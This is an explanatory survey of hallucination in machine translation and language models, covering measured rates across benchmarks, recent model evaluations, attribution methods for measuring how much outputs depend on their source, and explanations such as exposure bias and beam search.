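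Low hallucination rates also depend on how the test sentences were chosen. Wu and colleagues report that leading language models have rates at or near zero on older collections, such as the German–English one from Guerreiro and colleagues, and conclude that these tests are obsolete. But researchers built those collections from the failures of much smaller translation models. The result shows that newer models do not share those weaknesses, but it does not show how often they fail on other sentences.

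The ranking also calls for caution because two of the three judges, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had two of the three lowest rates. Wu and colleagues report that the judges agreed with the linguists on 94% to 100% of cases, depending on the type. But they measured this agreement on the finished collection, which contains only translations that the judges had flagged and the linguists had confirmed, so the figures do not show how often the judges miss a hallucination or wrongly flag a good translation.

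The collection is more informative about what triggers the failures. On the original four million sentences, the rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, and lowest for those between 100 and 499 characters, after which it rose again. Models tended to confuse related languages, such as writing Spanish instead of Portuguese, or languages that share a script, such as writing Chinese instead of Japanese. About two thirds of the hallucinations from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, while 69% of those from Qwen3-Max were invented additions. Counting only unsupported content would therefore exclude most of the cases from the first two models but keep most of those from Qwen3-Max.

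Wu and colleagues also suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs, makes models mix up languages more. DeepSeek-R1, which had more of this training than DeepSeek-V3, failed heavily on Vietnamese, while V3 had trouble with Arabic. This is weak evidence for a general effect, because it compares only two models and they had trouble with different languages.

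The language with the highest hallucination rate varies by model. Portuguese contributed 1,025 hallucinations to the collection and Chinese only 51, yet Chinese had the highest rate of the five languages tested with ALMA-7B-R. *TransClean* (2026) measures different failures, using a "noise rate" defined as the share of outputs that contain explanatory text or the wrong language. This rate includes correct translations that begin with "Here is the translation" but excludes invented content, such as a purchase on Tmall.

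### When a language is barely supported

The worst recent results come from languages with very little text online. In *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026) tested commercial systems in May and June 2026 on 2,100 sentences about Covid-19 in 36 languages. The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5.

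The language models did worst on Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, and Kanuri, spoken around Lake Chad. When translating these two languages into English, the models in many cases hallucinated the output for an entire section of the test, which contained 104 sentences of medical conversation. Other sections had severe failures too, such as GPT-5.4 translating a Kanuri sentence about time limits on surveillance as a remark about people having ten fingers and ten toes. Some errors were more dangerous because they stayed on topic. Given a Dinka passage explaining why the World Health Organization did not recommend coveralls, Gemini wrote that the organisation had not yet approved masks.

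In a small human evaluation by Bansal and colleagues, four people each compared the same 42 of Gemini's translations from Dinka with the English references. Each person put between 38% and 60% of them in the lowest category, which includes incomprehensible text and misleading mistranslations as well as hallucinations. The study did not count hallucinations separately. Gemini's figure was about 7% for Lingala and Eritrean Tigrinya, and the figure for Hindi was never above 2.4%.

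Some systems also failed by producing no translation. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to translate 62% of the Dinka sentences into English, usually citing insufficient knowledge of the language. Gemini returned nothing for 79% of the sentences it was asked to translate into Kanuri. Under the broadest definitions of hallucination, these systems would get much the same rate whether they refused or invented a translation, even though a refusal is much safer for a doctor than a fluent invention. OpenAI's content filters also blocked 28% of GPT-5.4's translations from Dinka, and Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether the filters were misfiring or the model was producing hateful text.

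Google Translate had a BLEU score of 24.5 when translating Kanuri into English, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini both scored 12.3, so a shortage of training text cannot be the whole explanation. Bansal and colleagues used mostly small, cheap models and turned off step-by-step reasoning in GPT-5.4, so stronger models might do better.

### Comparing the published rates

The table lists these rates alongside some from earlier sections. Only the two HalloMTBench rows share a definition of failure.

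| Source | Rate | What counts | Who or what decided | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations* | 0.01–0.46% | Meaning far from the source | Automatic similarity score | English news into five languages |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | At least 0.02% | Detached or repetitive output | Translators, after ten detectors | German text like the training data |
| Wu and colleagues, original sentences | About 0.03% | Wrong language, untranslated text, additions, repetition | Three language models, then linguists | English into 11 widely used languages |
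| *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models* | 0–0.025% with plenty of data, 2–15% with little | Low source contribution or repetition | Automatic detectors | Wikipedia text, to and from English |
| Obeysekara and Jayatilleke | 8.7% | Unsupported words | Trained detector, unchecked | Sinhala into English |
| Müller and colleagues | 35% | At least partly fluent but inadequate output | One annotator | Four fields absent from training |
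| Bansal and colleagues | 38–60% | Critical errors of any kind | Four readers | 42 Dinka sentences into English |
| Wu and colleagues, test set | 33–84% | As above | Three language models | Only sentences that had caused hallucinations |

The 0.02% for Guerreiro and colleagues is a share of all their model's translations, unlike the 9% they found among suspicious ones.

### What recent evaluations say about current models

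The main public comparison of translation systems is the yearly competition at WMT, a machine translation conference. Its organisers have had to make the test harder as systems improve. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on Cohere's translation model, describes an earlier WMT test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), an automatic evaluation of the 2026 entries, ranked GPT 5.5 consistently near the top across 21 language pairs and small open models near the bottom. These evaluations compare overall quality, so they do not give hallucination rates.

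The gap in translation quality between common and less common languages has become much smaller in the strongest models. In *Hy-MT3*, Tencent's Hunyuan team (2026) had two language models score translations from 0 to 100 against a reference. The table gives the results for translation to and from English.

| Model | 33 better-resourced languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
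| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Hy-MT2 (30B), Tencent's previous model | 92.1 | 67.8 |

An average score like this can rule out a very high hallucination rate. If the judges give unrelated output a score near zero, a model that averages 94 can produce such output at most about 6% of the time, even if all its other translations are perfect. M2M's average hallucination rate for languages with little data was 11% to 15%, though the languages were not the same. The average score can't distinguish a rate of 0.01% from 0.1%. If one translation in a thousand fell from 94 to zero, the average would drop by less than 0.1 points, less than the differences between these three leading models.

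A complete failure in one language would also lower an average over 64 languages by only about 1.5 points, so the average can hide it. The sentences come from a public test set of Wikipedia text, so the models may have seen some of them in training. The team also did not evaluate the three WMT26 directions from English into Ligurian, Ladin and Northern Sami, and earlier systems hallucinated most in small languages like these.

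*Hy-MT3* reports one error rate on more varied text, a set of 5,000 samples from real-world use. Omissions or additions appeared in 21.2% of the previous model's outputs, and the new model reduced that share by 74%, to about 5.5%. The new rate is far above the 0.03% for HalloMTBench's original sentences, but it includes missing content, which most definitions of hallucination exclude. It also counts an output with one extra phrase the same as one with a whole invented sentence.

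## How can one measure how much an output depends on its input?

A hallucination rate measures how often outputs contain material that the source does not support, but not whether the model used the source when it wrote that material. To find out, researchers either change or remove the source and measure how the model's probabilities change, or trace the computation behind each word back to the source and the target prefix (the output words that precede it). The two approaches can give different results for the same translation.

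### When input and output share no information

A generator ignores its input completely if each output has the same probability for every source:

p(y | x) = p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of output y averaged over all the sources the system receives. A model that wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful" for every German sentence would meet this condition, and nobody could learn anything about a source from its translation.

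Information theory measures the distance from this condition as mutual information:

I(X; Y) = the average of log₂ [ p(y | x) / p(y) ]

Mutual information is an average over the sources and the outputs that the model writes for them. It is measured in bits, and one bit means that knowing the source doubles the probability of the output. Mutual information is zero only if the model ignores its source, but a high value does not mean the translations are correct. A model that swapped "yes" and "no" in every sentence would preserve all the information in the source and still mistranslate many sentences.

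Nobody can average over every possible sentence, so *It's Easier to Translate out of English than into it* (Bugliarello, Mielke and colleagues, 2020) estimates a related quantity from the proceedings of the European Parliament. The researchers trained 40 Transformers to translate between English and 20 other languages, along with language models that had the same decoder design but no source. On average, an English test sentence carried 154.2 bits of uncertainty without the source and 57.3 bits with it, so the source supplied about 97 bits per sentence, ranging from 86.5 for Dutch to 106.1 for Romanian. These figures measure how much the source helps a model predict human translations on average across a test set, so a model could score high and still ignore the source in one sentence out of 5,000.

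### One word, with and without the source

The same comparison works for a single word if the prefix stays fixed. The source's contribution to the word's log-probability, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the word's probability with the source and its probability without it. For example, if a word has a probability of 0.60 with the source and 0.02 without it, the source makes the word 30 times as likely, which is 4.9 bits. If the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.28, the source adds only 0.1 bit. A negative value means the source made the word less likely.

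A small value doesn't necessarily indicate an error. After "in the middle", the word "of" might have a probability of 0.97 even without the source. Making the word certain would then add only about 0.04 bits, so function words like "of" will often have low values in good translations. A low value is more worrying for a name or a number, because the prefix usually leaves many possibilities open.

The value for one word can also miss a large effect on other words. Suppose that, in the second example, another word has a probability of 0.70 with the source and 0.02 without it. The source has greatly changed the prediction, although the first word's probability has barely moved. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) describes a measure that includes such effects by adding up the change over all possible outputs, each weighted by its probability with the source. For these two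 words, the total is 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70 × 5.1, or about 3.6 bits. Averaging this measure over all sources gives the mutual information.

In practice, the probability without the source is hard to find because a translation model expects a source. For HalOmi, Dale and colleagues gave the model an empty one, which is easy but an odd input for a translation system. *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2021) studies systems that also receive surrounding text. It uses a single model that can translate with or without that text, so the difference in probability cannot come from differences between two separately trained networks. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) applies the comparison word by word to find the words that become much more likely once the model has the context. Some decoding methods use a similar comparison to choose words.

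A comparison of this kind measures how much difference the source makes, which is not quite the same as how much the model uses it. One earlier method trained a second decoder that could not see the source and compared its predictions with those of the main decoder. Voita and colleagues object that the main decoder may still have used the source to make a prediction that the second decoder could make without it. For example, the main decoder might have used the German to predict "of" and arrived at the same probability that the English prefix alone would have given.

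### Tracing a prediction back through the network

Voita and colleagues therefore examined the model's computation, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a technique from image recognition. LRP treats the score of the model's highest-ranked word as a total relevance of 1. It then works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. Suppose a unit has a share of 0.20 and received contributions of +3, +1 and −2 from the layer below. The version that Voita and colleagues chose ignores negative contributions, so it passes back 0.15 to the first unit, 0.05 to the second and nothing to the third. The shares still add up to 1 after each step.

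In an encoder-decoder model, some of the relevance crosses from the decoder to the encoder at every decoder layer and continues down to the source words. The rest ends up on the words of the target prefix. For every output word,

source share + prefix share = 1

The source share is what earlier sections called source contribution. It is always 1 for the first word, which has no prefix.

Voita and colleagues applied the method to English–French Transformers trained on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. They averaged the results over 1,000 test pairs of identical length so that each position was comparable across sentences. The source share fell as the translation progressed, then dropped much further at the end-of-sentence marker. They had expected a decline, since a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which part of the source comes next and places more demands on fluency.

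They then made the model continue from the opening of an unrelated French sentence. Even a one-word random prefix sharply reduced the source share at every later position. The remaining source contribution was also spread over more of the source words, as if the model could no longer identify which ones to translate. The source share was higher with prefixes the model had generated than with prefixes from human translations, perhaps because the model's sentences are simpler.

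Training on more data generally raised the source share and concentrated it on fewer source words at a time. Minimum risk training, in which a model learns from scores for its own translations, also raised the source share, and the model trained this way had the highest share of those compared after a random prefix. Replacing 10% of the words in the training prefixes with random ones had a similar but weaker effect. Within a single training run, the source share first fell, then rose, then fell again as the model settled.

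The link with training data may not hold everywhere. Tourni and Wijaya (2023), in *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the analysis on French, Gujarati and Kazakh. They also found that the source share changes direction during training, but their French and Kazakh models relied heavily on the source when training data was scarce. Those models started from language models pretrained on ordinary text, unlike those of Voita and colleagues, so the studies do not directly contradict each other. A high source share also does not guarantee good translation, since the English–Kazakh model with 22,000 sentence pairs scored only 2.4 BLEU.

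### ALTI+

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) presents ALTI+, another way to divide a prediction between source and prefix. ALTI+ measures how much each input vector contributes to the output of each layer, instead of passing a final score backwards. An attention layer's output is roughly a sum of vectors, one for each input position. The closer one of these vectors is to the sum, the larger the contribution ALTI+ assigns to it.

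For instance, suppose a layer's output is (4, 2), the sum of (3, 2) from one word and (1, 0) from another. The distance between two vectors is the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates, so the first word's vector is 1 away from the output and the second word's is 5 away. ALTI+ subtracts each distance from the size of the output, which is 4 + 2 = 6, leaving 5 and 1. The first word therefore contributes 5 of the total of 6, or 83%, and the second contributes 17%.

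ALTI+ extends the contributions measured in single layers to the whole network by multiplying them along each path from an input word to the final layer and adding up the paths. It also includes the residual connection, through which the decoder's existing state bypasses cross-attention. This matters because most of the information may travel this way, and ALTI+ assigns that part to the prefix.

LRP explains why one particular word got a high score. ALTI+ explains the decoder's last vector, before the step that turns it into probabilities for words, so it cannot show why the model scored "friendly" above "kind". Dale and colleagues chose ALTI+ for their German–English study of natural hallucinations because it takes less computation than LRP.

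Ferrando and colleagues provoked hallucinations by inserting a meaningless token into the prefix of a German–English model, and the source share fell, as in the random-prefix experiment. They also found that the small M2M-100 model had a markedly lower source share when translating from English into Zulu or Xhosa than in the opposite direction. They suggest that a prefix in a language the model handles poorly may disturb it much as a random prefix does, though they did not test this. The later survey of multilingual models found that the same model hallucinated more often when translating out of English than into it, which fits this suggestion.

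In HalOmi's examples of natural translations into Spanish, a correct translation of a sentence about Larry Grayson had an average source share of 0.64. When the source was only a time stamp and the model wrote a sentence about a social security bill, the share was 0.23. But when the model translated "Bye" as *Hasta luego, amigo*, adding the word "friend", the share was 0.58, the same as for a correct translation of "Jeez".

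### High source share, unrelated output

The random prefixes and inserted tokens show what happens when a researcher disturbs the text a model has written so far, but not what happens when the model writes unrelated text unaided. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) investigated this in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, using an English–Chinese Transformer trained on 18 million sentence pairs. They altered 50,000 training sentences by deleting letters, capitalising words or adding a token at the start. They counted a new translation as a hallucination if the original translation was reasonable and the two had almost nothing in common. This gave 2,200 pairs of a good translation and a hallucination from nearly the same source. In one pair, a few spelling mistakes in a sentence about Republicans Abroad produced a translation about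 administrators' right to delete comments.

Xu and colleagues used LRP to compare the two members of each pair. The hallucinations had a slightly higher source share, by about 0.1, although it should have been lower if the model had been neglecting its source. The pattern of contributions within the source distinguished the hallucinations. They drew on a smaller proportion of the source words, especially those near the beginning, and the contributions stayed almost the same from one output word to the next.

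A made-up example with a three-word source shows the difference. In a good translation, the source words might contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 to one output word and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 to the next, as the model moves through the sentence. In a hallucination, they might contribute 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1 both times. The total source share is 0.8 for each output word in both cases. To measure how static the contributions are, Xu and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the contributions to neighbouring stretches of the output. Here it would be 0.34 for the good translation and 1 for the hallucination.

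They then built a detector from these patterns, a network with fewer than 400 parameters. It used the static measure and the relative contributions of the first and last source words, but not the overall source share. They trained it on about 1,000 translations of original and altered sentences and tested it on translations of unaltered text from unfamiliar fields, which three bilingual annotators had labelled. The English–Chinese test set had 408 translations of TED talks, of which 111 were detached hallucinations. The German–English set had 423 translations of European Union law, of which 189 were detached hallucinations. The table gives the AUROC scores.

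| Detector | English–Chinese | German–English |
|---|---|---|
| Source contribution patterns from LRP | 96.5 | 91.4 |
| The same patterns from attention weights | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| XLM-R trained on manufactured hallucinations | 93.3 | 45.6 |
| Quality estimation (COMET-QE) | 89.4 | 82.4 |
| Sentence similarity (LASER) | 75.3 | 89.5 |
| The translation model's own probability | 49.8 | 37.7 |

The detector's accuracy depended almost entirely on the static pattern. Without it, the score fell to 80.0 for English–Chinese and 76.6 for German–English. Removing the contributions of the first and last words barely changed the English–Chinese score and slightly raised the German–English score, to 92.7. The detector also missed some hallucinations that Xu and colleagues attribute to the model mistranslating a long stretch of rare words, rather than to a breakdown in how it used the source. On 10,000 ordinary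 news sentences, where hallucinations are rare, nine of the 20 translations the detector ranked as most suspicious were hallucinations.

These results seem to conflict with those of Dale and colleagues, who found that a low source share identified fully detached German–English translations almost perfectly. But Xu and colleagues compared source shares only for hallucinations they had provoked by altering the source, while Dale and colleagues used natural ones. The attribution methods also differed, with Xu and colleagues using LRP and Dale and colleagues using ALTI+. Neither study ran both methods on both kinds of hallucination in the same model, so the reason for the disagreement remains unclear.

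A high source share is compatible with very little mutual information. If a model based a whole translation on the opening *Die* of a German sentence, the source would contribute a great deal to the computation. But the translation would reveal almost nothing about which sentence the model had received, because thousands of German sentences begin with *Die*. A static pattern may be a better warning sign, because a model that keeps using the same source words cannot be translating the rest.

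### Looking back at the document

In a decoder-only language model, a single set of attention weights covers both the source and the output so far. The way they divide between the two might therefore show how much the model relies on each. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, calculate a "lookback ratio" for each attention head:

lookback ratio = A(context) / [ A(context) + A(output) ]

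A(context) is the average attention per prompt word, and A(output) is the average per word the model has already written. Suppose a 100-word document receives 60% of the attention and ten words of output receive 40%. The averages are 0.006 and 0.04, so the ratio is only 0.13, although the document gets most of the attention. *LEMON* (2026), a more recent method for monitoring language models, sets A(output) to zero for the first word of a response, so the ratio for that word is always 1, as the source share is in LRP.

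Chuang and colleagues tested the ratio on 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions about documents, all generated by Llama 2 7B. GPT-4o marked the hallucinated passages, and its labels agreed with human judgement in 97% of a sample of 70. They then trained a linear classifier to predict those labels from the ratios of all 1,024 attention heads. It had an AUROC of 85.3 when trained on answers and tested on summaries, and 82.0 the other way round. In both tests, the passages to be judged had already been marked out. When the text was instead split into fixed chunks of eight tokens, which may mix supported and unsupported words, the scores fell to about 66.

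For some attention heads, more attention to the document predicted fewer hallucinations, but for others, more attention to the model's own output predicted a truthful passage. Neither group alone predicted hallucinations as well as a selection of heads from both. Chuang and colleagues suggest that some heads keep the output faithful to the document while others keep it consistent with itself. If so, averaging attention to the source over the whole model would mix two signals that have opposite relationships to hallucination.

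### Which passage led to this sentence?

Someone reading a summary of a long document may want to know which parts of it led to a given statement. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, call this task context attribution. They distinguish a passage that caused the model to write a statement from one that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, that sentence caused the statement even though no passage supports it.

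Their method removes random sets of sentences from the document and records how the probability of the original statement changes. It then fits a linear formula that predicts the probability from which sentences are present, and each sentence's weight in the formula becomes its score. The fitting procedure pushes most weights to zero, because usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement. For a response about the weather in Antarctica, 32 such trials were enough to score a context of 98 sentences, whereas removing each sentence in turn would have taken 98 trials. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes ways to approximate those one-by-one removals with less computation. One is to use a smaller model in place of the original, though the smaller the model, the less closely its scores match the original's.

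If a model could have written a statement without the document, removing the relevant sentence from the document changes little, so that sentence gets a low score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider the low score correct, since it indicates that the statement came from the model's training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, consider it a failure. In their example, a manual states that a command works in an older version of a programming library. The model may already know this, so the supporting passage scores no higher than an irrelevant one, and a system that discards low-scoring passages would discard the evidence a reader needs.

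Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned a model on some of the relevant knowledge and compared how four attribution methods ranked passages before and after. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement for Llama 3 8B was between 0.36 and 0.43. They conclude that the scores depend on what the model knows as well as on what the passage contributes. A low score for a passage that the model did not need is correct for someone investigating whether the model ignored its input, but it misleads someone who is checking a claim.

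Every method that looks at one output word at a time also misses indirect influence. If the source determines the first word and the first word determines the second, the source has influenced both, but these methods credit the second to the prefix. Some of the decline in source share along a translation is probably due to this. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a method that traces influence through the model's earlier output back to the prompt. However, the first word of a translation has a source share of 1, so adding up all the indirect influence would give every later word a share of 1 too, even in a hallucination. Such a method can help show which parts of the source mattered, but not how far the model had moved away from it.

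### Where the methods disagree

Studies conflict on how much the marker at the end of the source sentence influences a translation. Using LRP, Voita and colleagues found that it had much more influence than an average source word. Xu and colleagues found that it supplied 11.2% of the source contribution in good translations, about three times what it would supply if every token in a 30-token sentence contributed equally. Ferrando and colleagues found that it received a lot of attention but contributed almost nothing to the decoder through cross-attention. Ferrando and colleagues measured a single layer rather than the path back to the input, and the languages differed, but a researcher who knew only one of these results would still draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

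Researchers have no agreed standard for deciding which method is right. They often compare attributions with word alignments made by people. The contributions that Ferrando and colleagues calculate have an error rate of 38.8% on this test, compared with 47.7% for attention weights. But a model need not process a sentence the way a person would align it, so an accurate account of what the model did might match the human alignments less well.

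A more basic weakness of attention weights is that each one multiplies a vector, and if the vector is close to zero, even a large weight adds almost nothing. Earlier work had found such vectors at the final punctuation mark and the end marker. Ferrando and colleagues found that the more attention the end marker received, the more information came from the prefix through the bypass. This supports the idea that attention goes to the marker, where it has little effect, when the next word depends little on the source. When Xu and colleagues replaced LRP contributions with attention weights, hallucinations without repetition appeared less static than good translations, instead of more static. Attention can still help to predict hallucinations, as in the lookback ratio, but a classifier can use any pattern that correlates with them, whether or not it reflects how the model used its source.

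A more direct check is to delete the passages with the highest scores and measure how far the probability of the response falls, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do. If the probability hardly changes, the method has probably highlighted the wrong text. But Trinh and colleagues point out that this check has the same limitation as the methods it evaluates, because deleting a passage also has little effect when the model has already learned the information in it.

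## Why does a model that has left its input not return to it?

A translation model has access to the whole source each time it generates a word, so one wrong word need not make the rest of the sentence wrong. In a detached hallucination, the rest is wrong too. An explanation has to cover how the output first departs from the source and why the model does not recover even though the source is still available.

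### One extra word

Agarwal and colleagues found that adding a single word to the source could turn a good translation into a hallucination. They counted a hallucination when adjusted BLEU was above 0.09 for the original translation and at most 0.01 for the new one. Raunak and colleagues later based their test on this one and used the same thresholds. The blog post *Hallucination*, an undated summary of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues, gives further details. The adjusted score counts only shared words (weight 1.0) and shared word pairs (weight 0.8). The researchers inserted one token at the beginning of the source, at the end, in the second-to-last position or at a random point in the middle. The token was a punctuation mark or came from the 100 most common tokens, the 100 least common or 100 of intermediate frequency.

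The main model was a recurrent network, the usual design before the Transformer. According to the blog post, the researchers could make it hallucinate on 73% of German–English test sentences with greedy search and on 48% with beam search. A sentence counted if at least one of many possible insertions made the model hallucinate, so a single random insertion would do so far less often. A very small Transformer hallucinated about 15% of the time. Some outputs were fluent sentences unrelated to the source, and others were ungrammatical loops, text left mostly in German, or translations that jumped straight to the end.

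The choice of word and its position can affect the result. *Reducing Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation with Feature Attribution* (2022) describes a similar test on 200 Romanian sentences that a model had translated well. A placeholder for an unknown word severely damaged the translations, but it did less damage the later it came in the sentence. The common Romanian word *e* was less likely to cause a hallucination in the same positions.

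A model that rewrites its whole output because of one extra source word is extremely sensitive to its source, yet the new output hardly reflects the source words that stayed the same. The sensitivity and the neglect can occur at different points in the output. The extra word may change the model's choice of opening, and the opening then determines what follows more than the source does. Ferrando and colleagues and Voita and colleagues both found that disturbing the prefix can reduce a model's use of an unaltered source.

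Agarwal and colleagues investigated whether an unstable decoder could be the cause. In a recurrent decoder, each step starts from the state left by the previous step, so a small difference at the start could grow until the output has nothing to do with the original translation. They found signs of hallucination in measures of the decoder's stability, but instability could be a symptom rather than the cause. When they replaced the network's recurrent units with a type that cannot behave chaotically, the hallucination rate rose significantly, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. The replacement may have changed more than stability, however, so decoder instability remains an unproven explanation.

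### Training on perfect beginnings

Exposure bias offers a more specific explanation. Standard training, also called teacher forcing, uses prefixes of the reference translation. A good continuation of such a prefix is also a correct translation of the source, so the model can safely rely on the prefix during training. It is never trained on a prefix that conflicts with the source, so it has no chance to learn how to handle one.

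Wang and Sennrich give an example from their medical model, which translated the subtitle *Wir haben ihn gefunden* ("We found him") as "Do not pass it". Once the model has written "Do not", no natural continuation means "We found him", and the decoder cannot delete those words. It could still use the source to choose the least bad ending, but it was not trained to do this.

Their standard models hallucinated in 33% to 35% of translations from unfamiliar fields, compared with 1% to 2% on medical text. This difference shows that unfamiliar input matters, but it doesn't show that exposure bias is responsible. To test that, Wang and Sennrich took the trained models and continued training them with a different objective, minimum risk training, in which a model learns from translations that it produces itself. The objective is to minimise

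risk = Σ₍ₓ, ᵧ₎ Σ_ỹ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here x is a source, y its reference and ỹ a candidate translation. The researchers set the loss Δ(ỹ, y) to 1 minus the candidate's smoothed BLEU score. Summing over every possible translation is infeasible, so they sampled four from the model for each source and rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1.

Suppose there are only two candidates, "We have found him" with a loss of 0.4 and "Do not pass it" with a loss of 1. If each has a probability of 0.5, the risk is 0.7. If training moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the risk falls to 0.46. The model thus learns that beginning a sentence with "Do not" leads to a high loss for this source, which it could not learn from teacher forcing.

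Minimum risk training reduced the hallucination rate on unfamiliar fields from 35% to 29% in one model and from 33% to 26% in a second, which also used label smoothing. Label smoothing discourages overconfidence by reserving a little probability for words other than the correct one. Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 translations rated per system. Minimum risk training also raised BLEU on those fields by 0.5 and 0.8 points but barely changed it on medical text. Label smoothing alone raised BLEU by 1.5 points but lowered the hallucination rate by only two percentage points, so a general improvement in quality does not easily explain the effect of minimum risk training.

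The evidence for exposure bias is still indirect. Minimum risk training changes the prefixes that the model learns from, but it also rewards whole sentences instead of single words, and either change could have helped. The annotators counted an output as a hallucination only if it was at least partly fluent, so some of the reduction came from outputs that became less fluent. For a line from the Koran about not listening to the *Ableugner* (deniers), the standard model wrote "Do not drive or use machines", and the retrained one wrote "Do not apply to dleugner". Wang and Sennrich reasonably prefer the second, which at least partly copies the German word, though it is not a good translation. They conclude that exposure bias is only part of the cause, because roughly four fifths of the hallucinations remained.

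### No penalty for carrying on

Their measurement of word probabilities suggests why a model continues after a wrong start. After the first few words, the standard model gave random medical sentences about the same probability per word as the correct references. The probabilities therefore do little to steer a model away from an unrelated sentence once it has begun one.

After minimum risk training, the model gave higher probability to the later words of both references and unrelated sentences, but the increase was larger for the references. This widened the gap between them, so each further word of an unrelated sentence now made that sentence slightly less probable relative to the reference. Wang and Sennrich think the gap widened because the model relied more on the source, though they did not measure the source's contribution. Voita and colleagues later measured it and found that minimum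 risk training increased it.

The random sentences had one advantage in the comparison because they were medical English, while the references came from subtitles, software, law and the Koran. Some later words in the random sentences may have scored highly only because medical phrasing was familiar to the model. That cannot explain the similar pattern on medical sources, where the references were medical too.

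The experiment also scored each sentence on its own prefix. A more direct test of recovery would have started the model on a wrong sentence and measured whether it continued that sentence or returned to the source.

### Why a wider search can make things worse

If the source matters mostly at the first few words, a more thorough search can do harm. Suppose a faithful output has a first word with probability 0.6 and ten more words with probability 0.45 each. An unrelated output has a first word with probability 0.05, but its other ten words form a familiar sentence and have probability 0.6 each. The totals are

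faithful: 0.6 × 0.45¹⁰ = 0.00020

unrelated: 0.05 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.00030

Greedy search chooses the first word whose probability is 0.6, so it never finds the unrelated output. Beam search finds that output only if its opening stays among the k most probable partial outputs. The opening starts out 12 times less probable than the faithful one, and its later words make up the difference only because they are more probable than the faithful ones. This takes nine more words. Until then, slight variations on the faithful translation can fill the beam, so a beam of 50 may keep the unrelated opening when a beam of 4 does not.

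Wang and Sennrich had people rate translations made with three beam sizes. The table gives the share of translations that were hallucinations on text from unfamiliar fields, with BLEU scores in brackets.

| Training | Beam of 1 (greedy) | Beam of 4 | Beam of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% (8.9) | 35% (9.7) | 37% (9.3) |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 24% (9.1) | 29% (10.2) | 33% (9.9) |
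| Label smoothing | 27% (10.6) | 33% (11.2) | 39% (9.4) |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 24% (11.3) | 26% (12.0) | 32% (10.9) |

With label smoothing, the hallucination rate rose from 27% with the narrowest beam to 39% with the widest. The figures for those two beams come from 200 translations per system, so differences of two or three points could be chance. But the rate rose with beam size in every row. BLEU was highest in every row with a beam of 4, where the hallucination rate was already higher than with greedy search, so a developer who chose the beam size by BLEU would have unknowingly accepted more hallucinations.

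Greedy search still hallucinated in about a quarter of cases. It would never hallucinate in the worked example, because the faithful opening is the more probable one. On unfamiliar text, then, the most probable opening must often be wrong already, and a wide beam adds further hallucinations.

Beam search had the opposite effect in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, where it lowered the share of breakable sentences from 73% to 48%. The difference is probably due to the source sentences, which the model in that experiment could translate well. If an extra word briefly makes a bad opening the most probable, beam search can keep the good opening too, and choose it if its later words are more probable. On unfamiliar text, the later words of a faithful translation may not be more probable.

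Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, found a similar problem in models that start copying the source instead of translating it. In 1.1% to 2.0% of the training pairs they examined, the translation was largely a copy of the source. Their English–French model gave a low probability to copying the first source word, about the same as the share of copies in its training data. After three copied words, however, it was almost certain to copy the next. A wide beam is more likely to keep the improbable first word, and the copy then soon outscores the other candidates. The share of copies in the output rose from 2.6% with greedy search to 3.5% with a beam of 20.

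Ott and colleagues confirmed the cause by adding pairs whose target copies the source to clean English–German training data. When copies made up 1% of the pairs, BLEU fell by 3.3 points with a beam of 20. At 10%, it fell by more than half for every search except greedy. Copying shows how a model can be unlikely to start a certain kind of output but almost certain to continue it once started. It is not a typical hallucination, though, because everything in a copied sentence comes from the source.

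Hallucinations and copies are only part of the reason wide beams do badly. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) notes that many researchers blame a bias towards short outputs. *Leveraging Sentence Similarity in Natural Language Generation* (2019) cites work that found the same decline in image captioning and summarisation as in translation.

### Do errors really build up?

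The end of a translation is often worse than its beginning, as we would expect if each mistake made the next more likely. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation*, argue that researchers have overstated the role of these accumulated errors. They trained some models to write from left to right and others from right to left, then scored each half of the output separately. For German to English, the left-to-right model scored 10.17 BLEU on the left half and 8.39 on the right. The right-to-left model writes the left half last, so accumulated errors should have made that half worse, but it scored 9.41 on the left half and 7.83 on the right.

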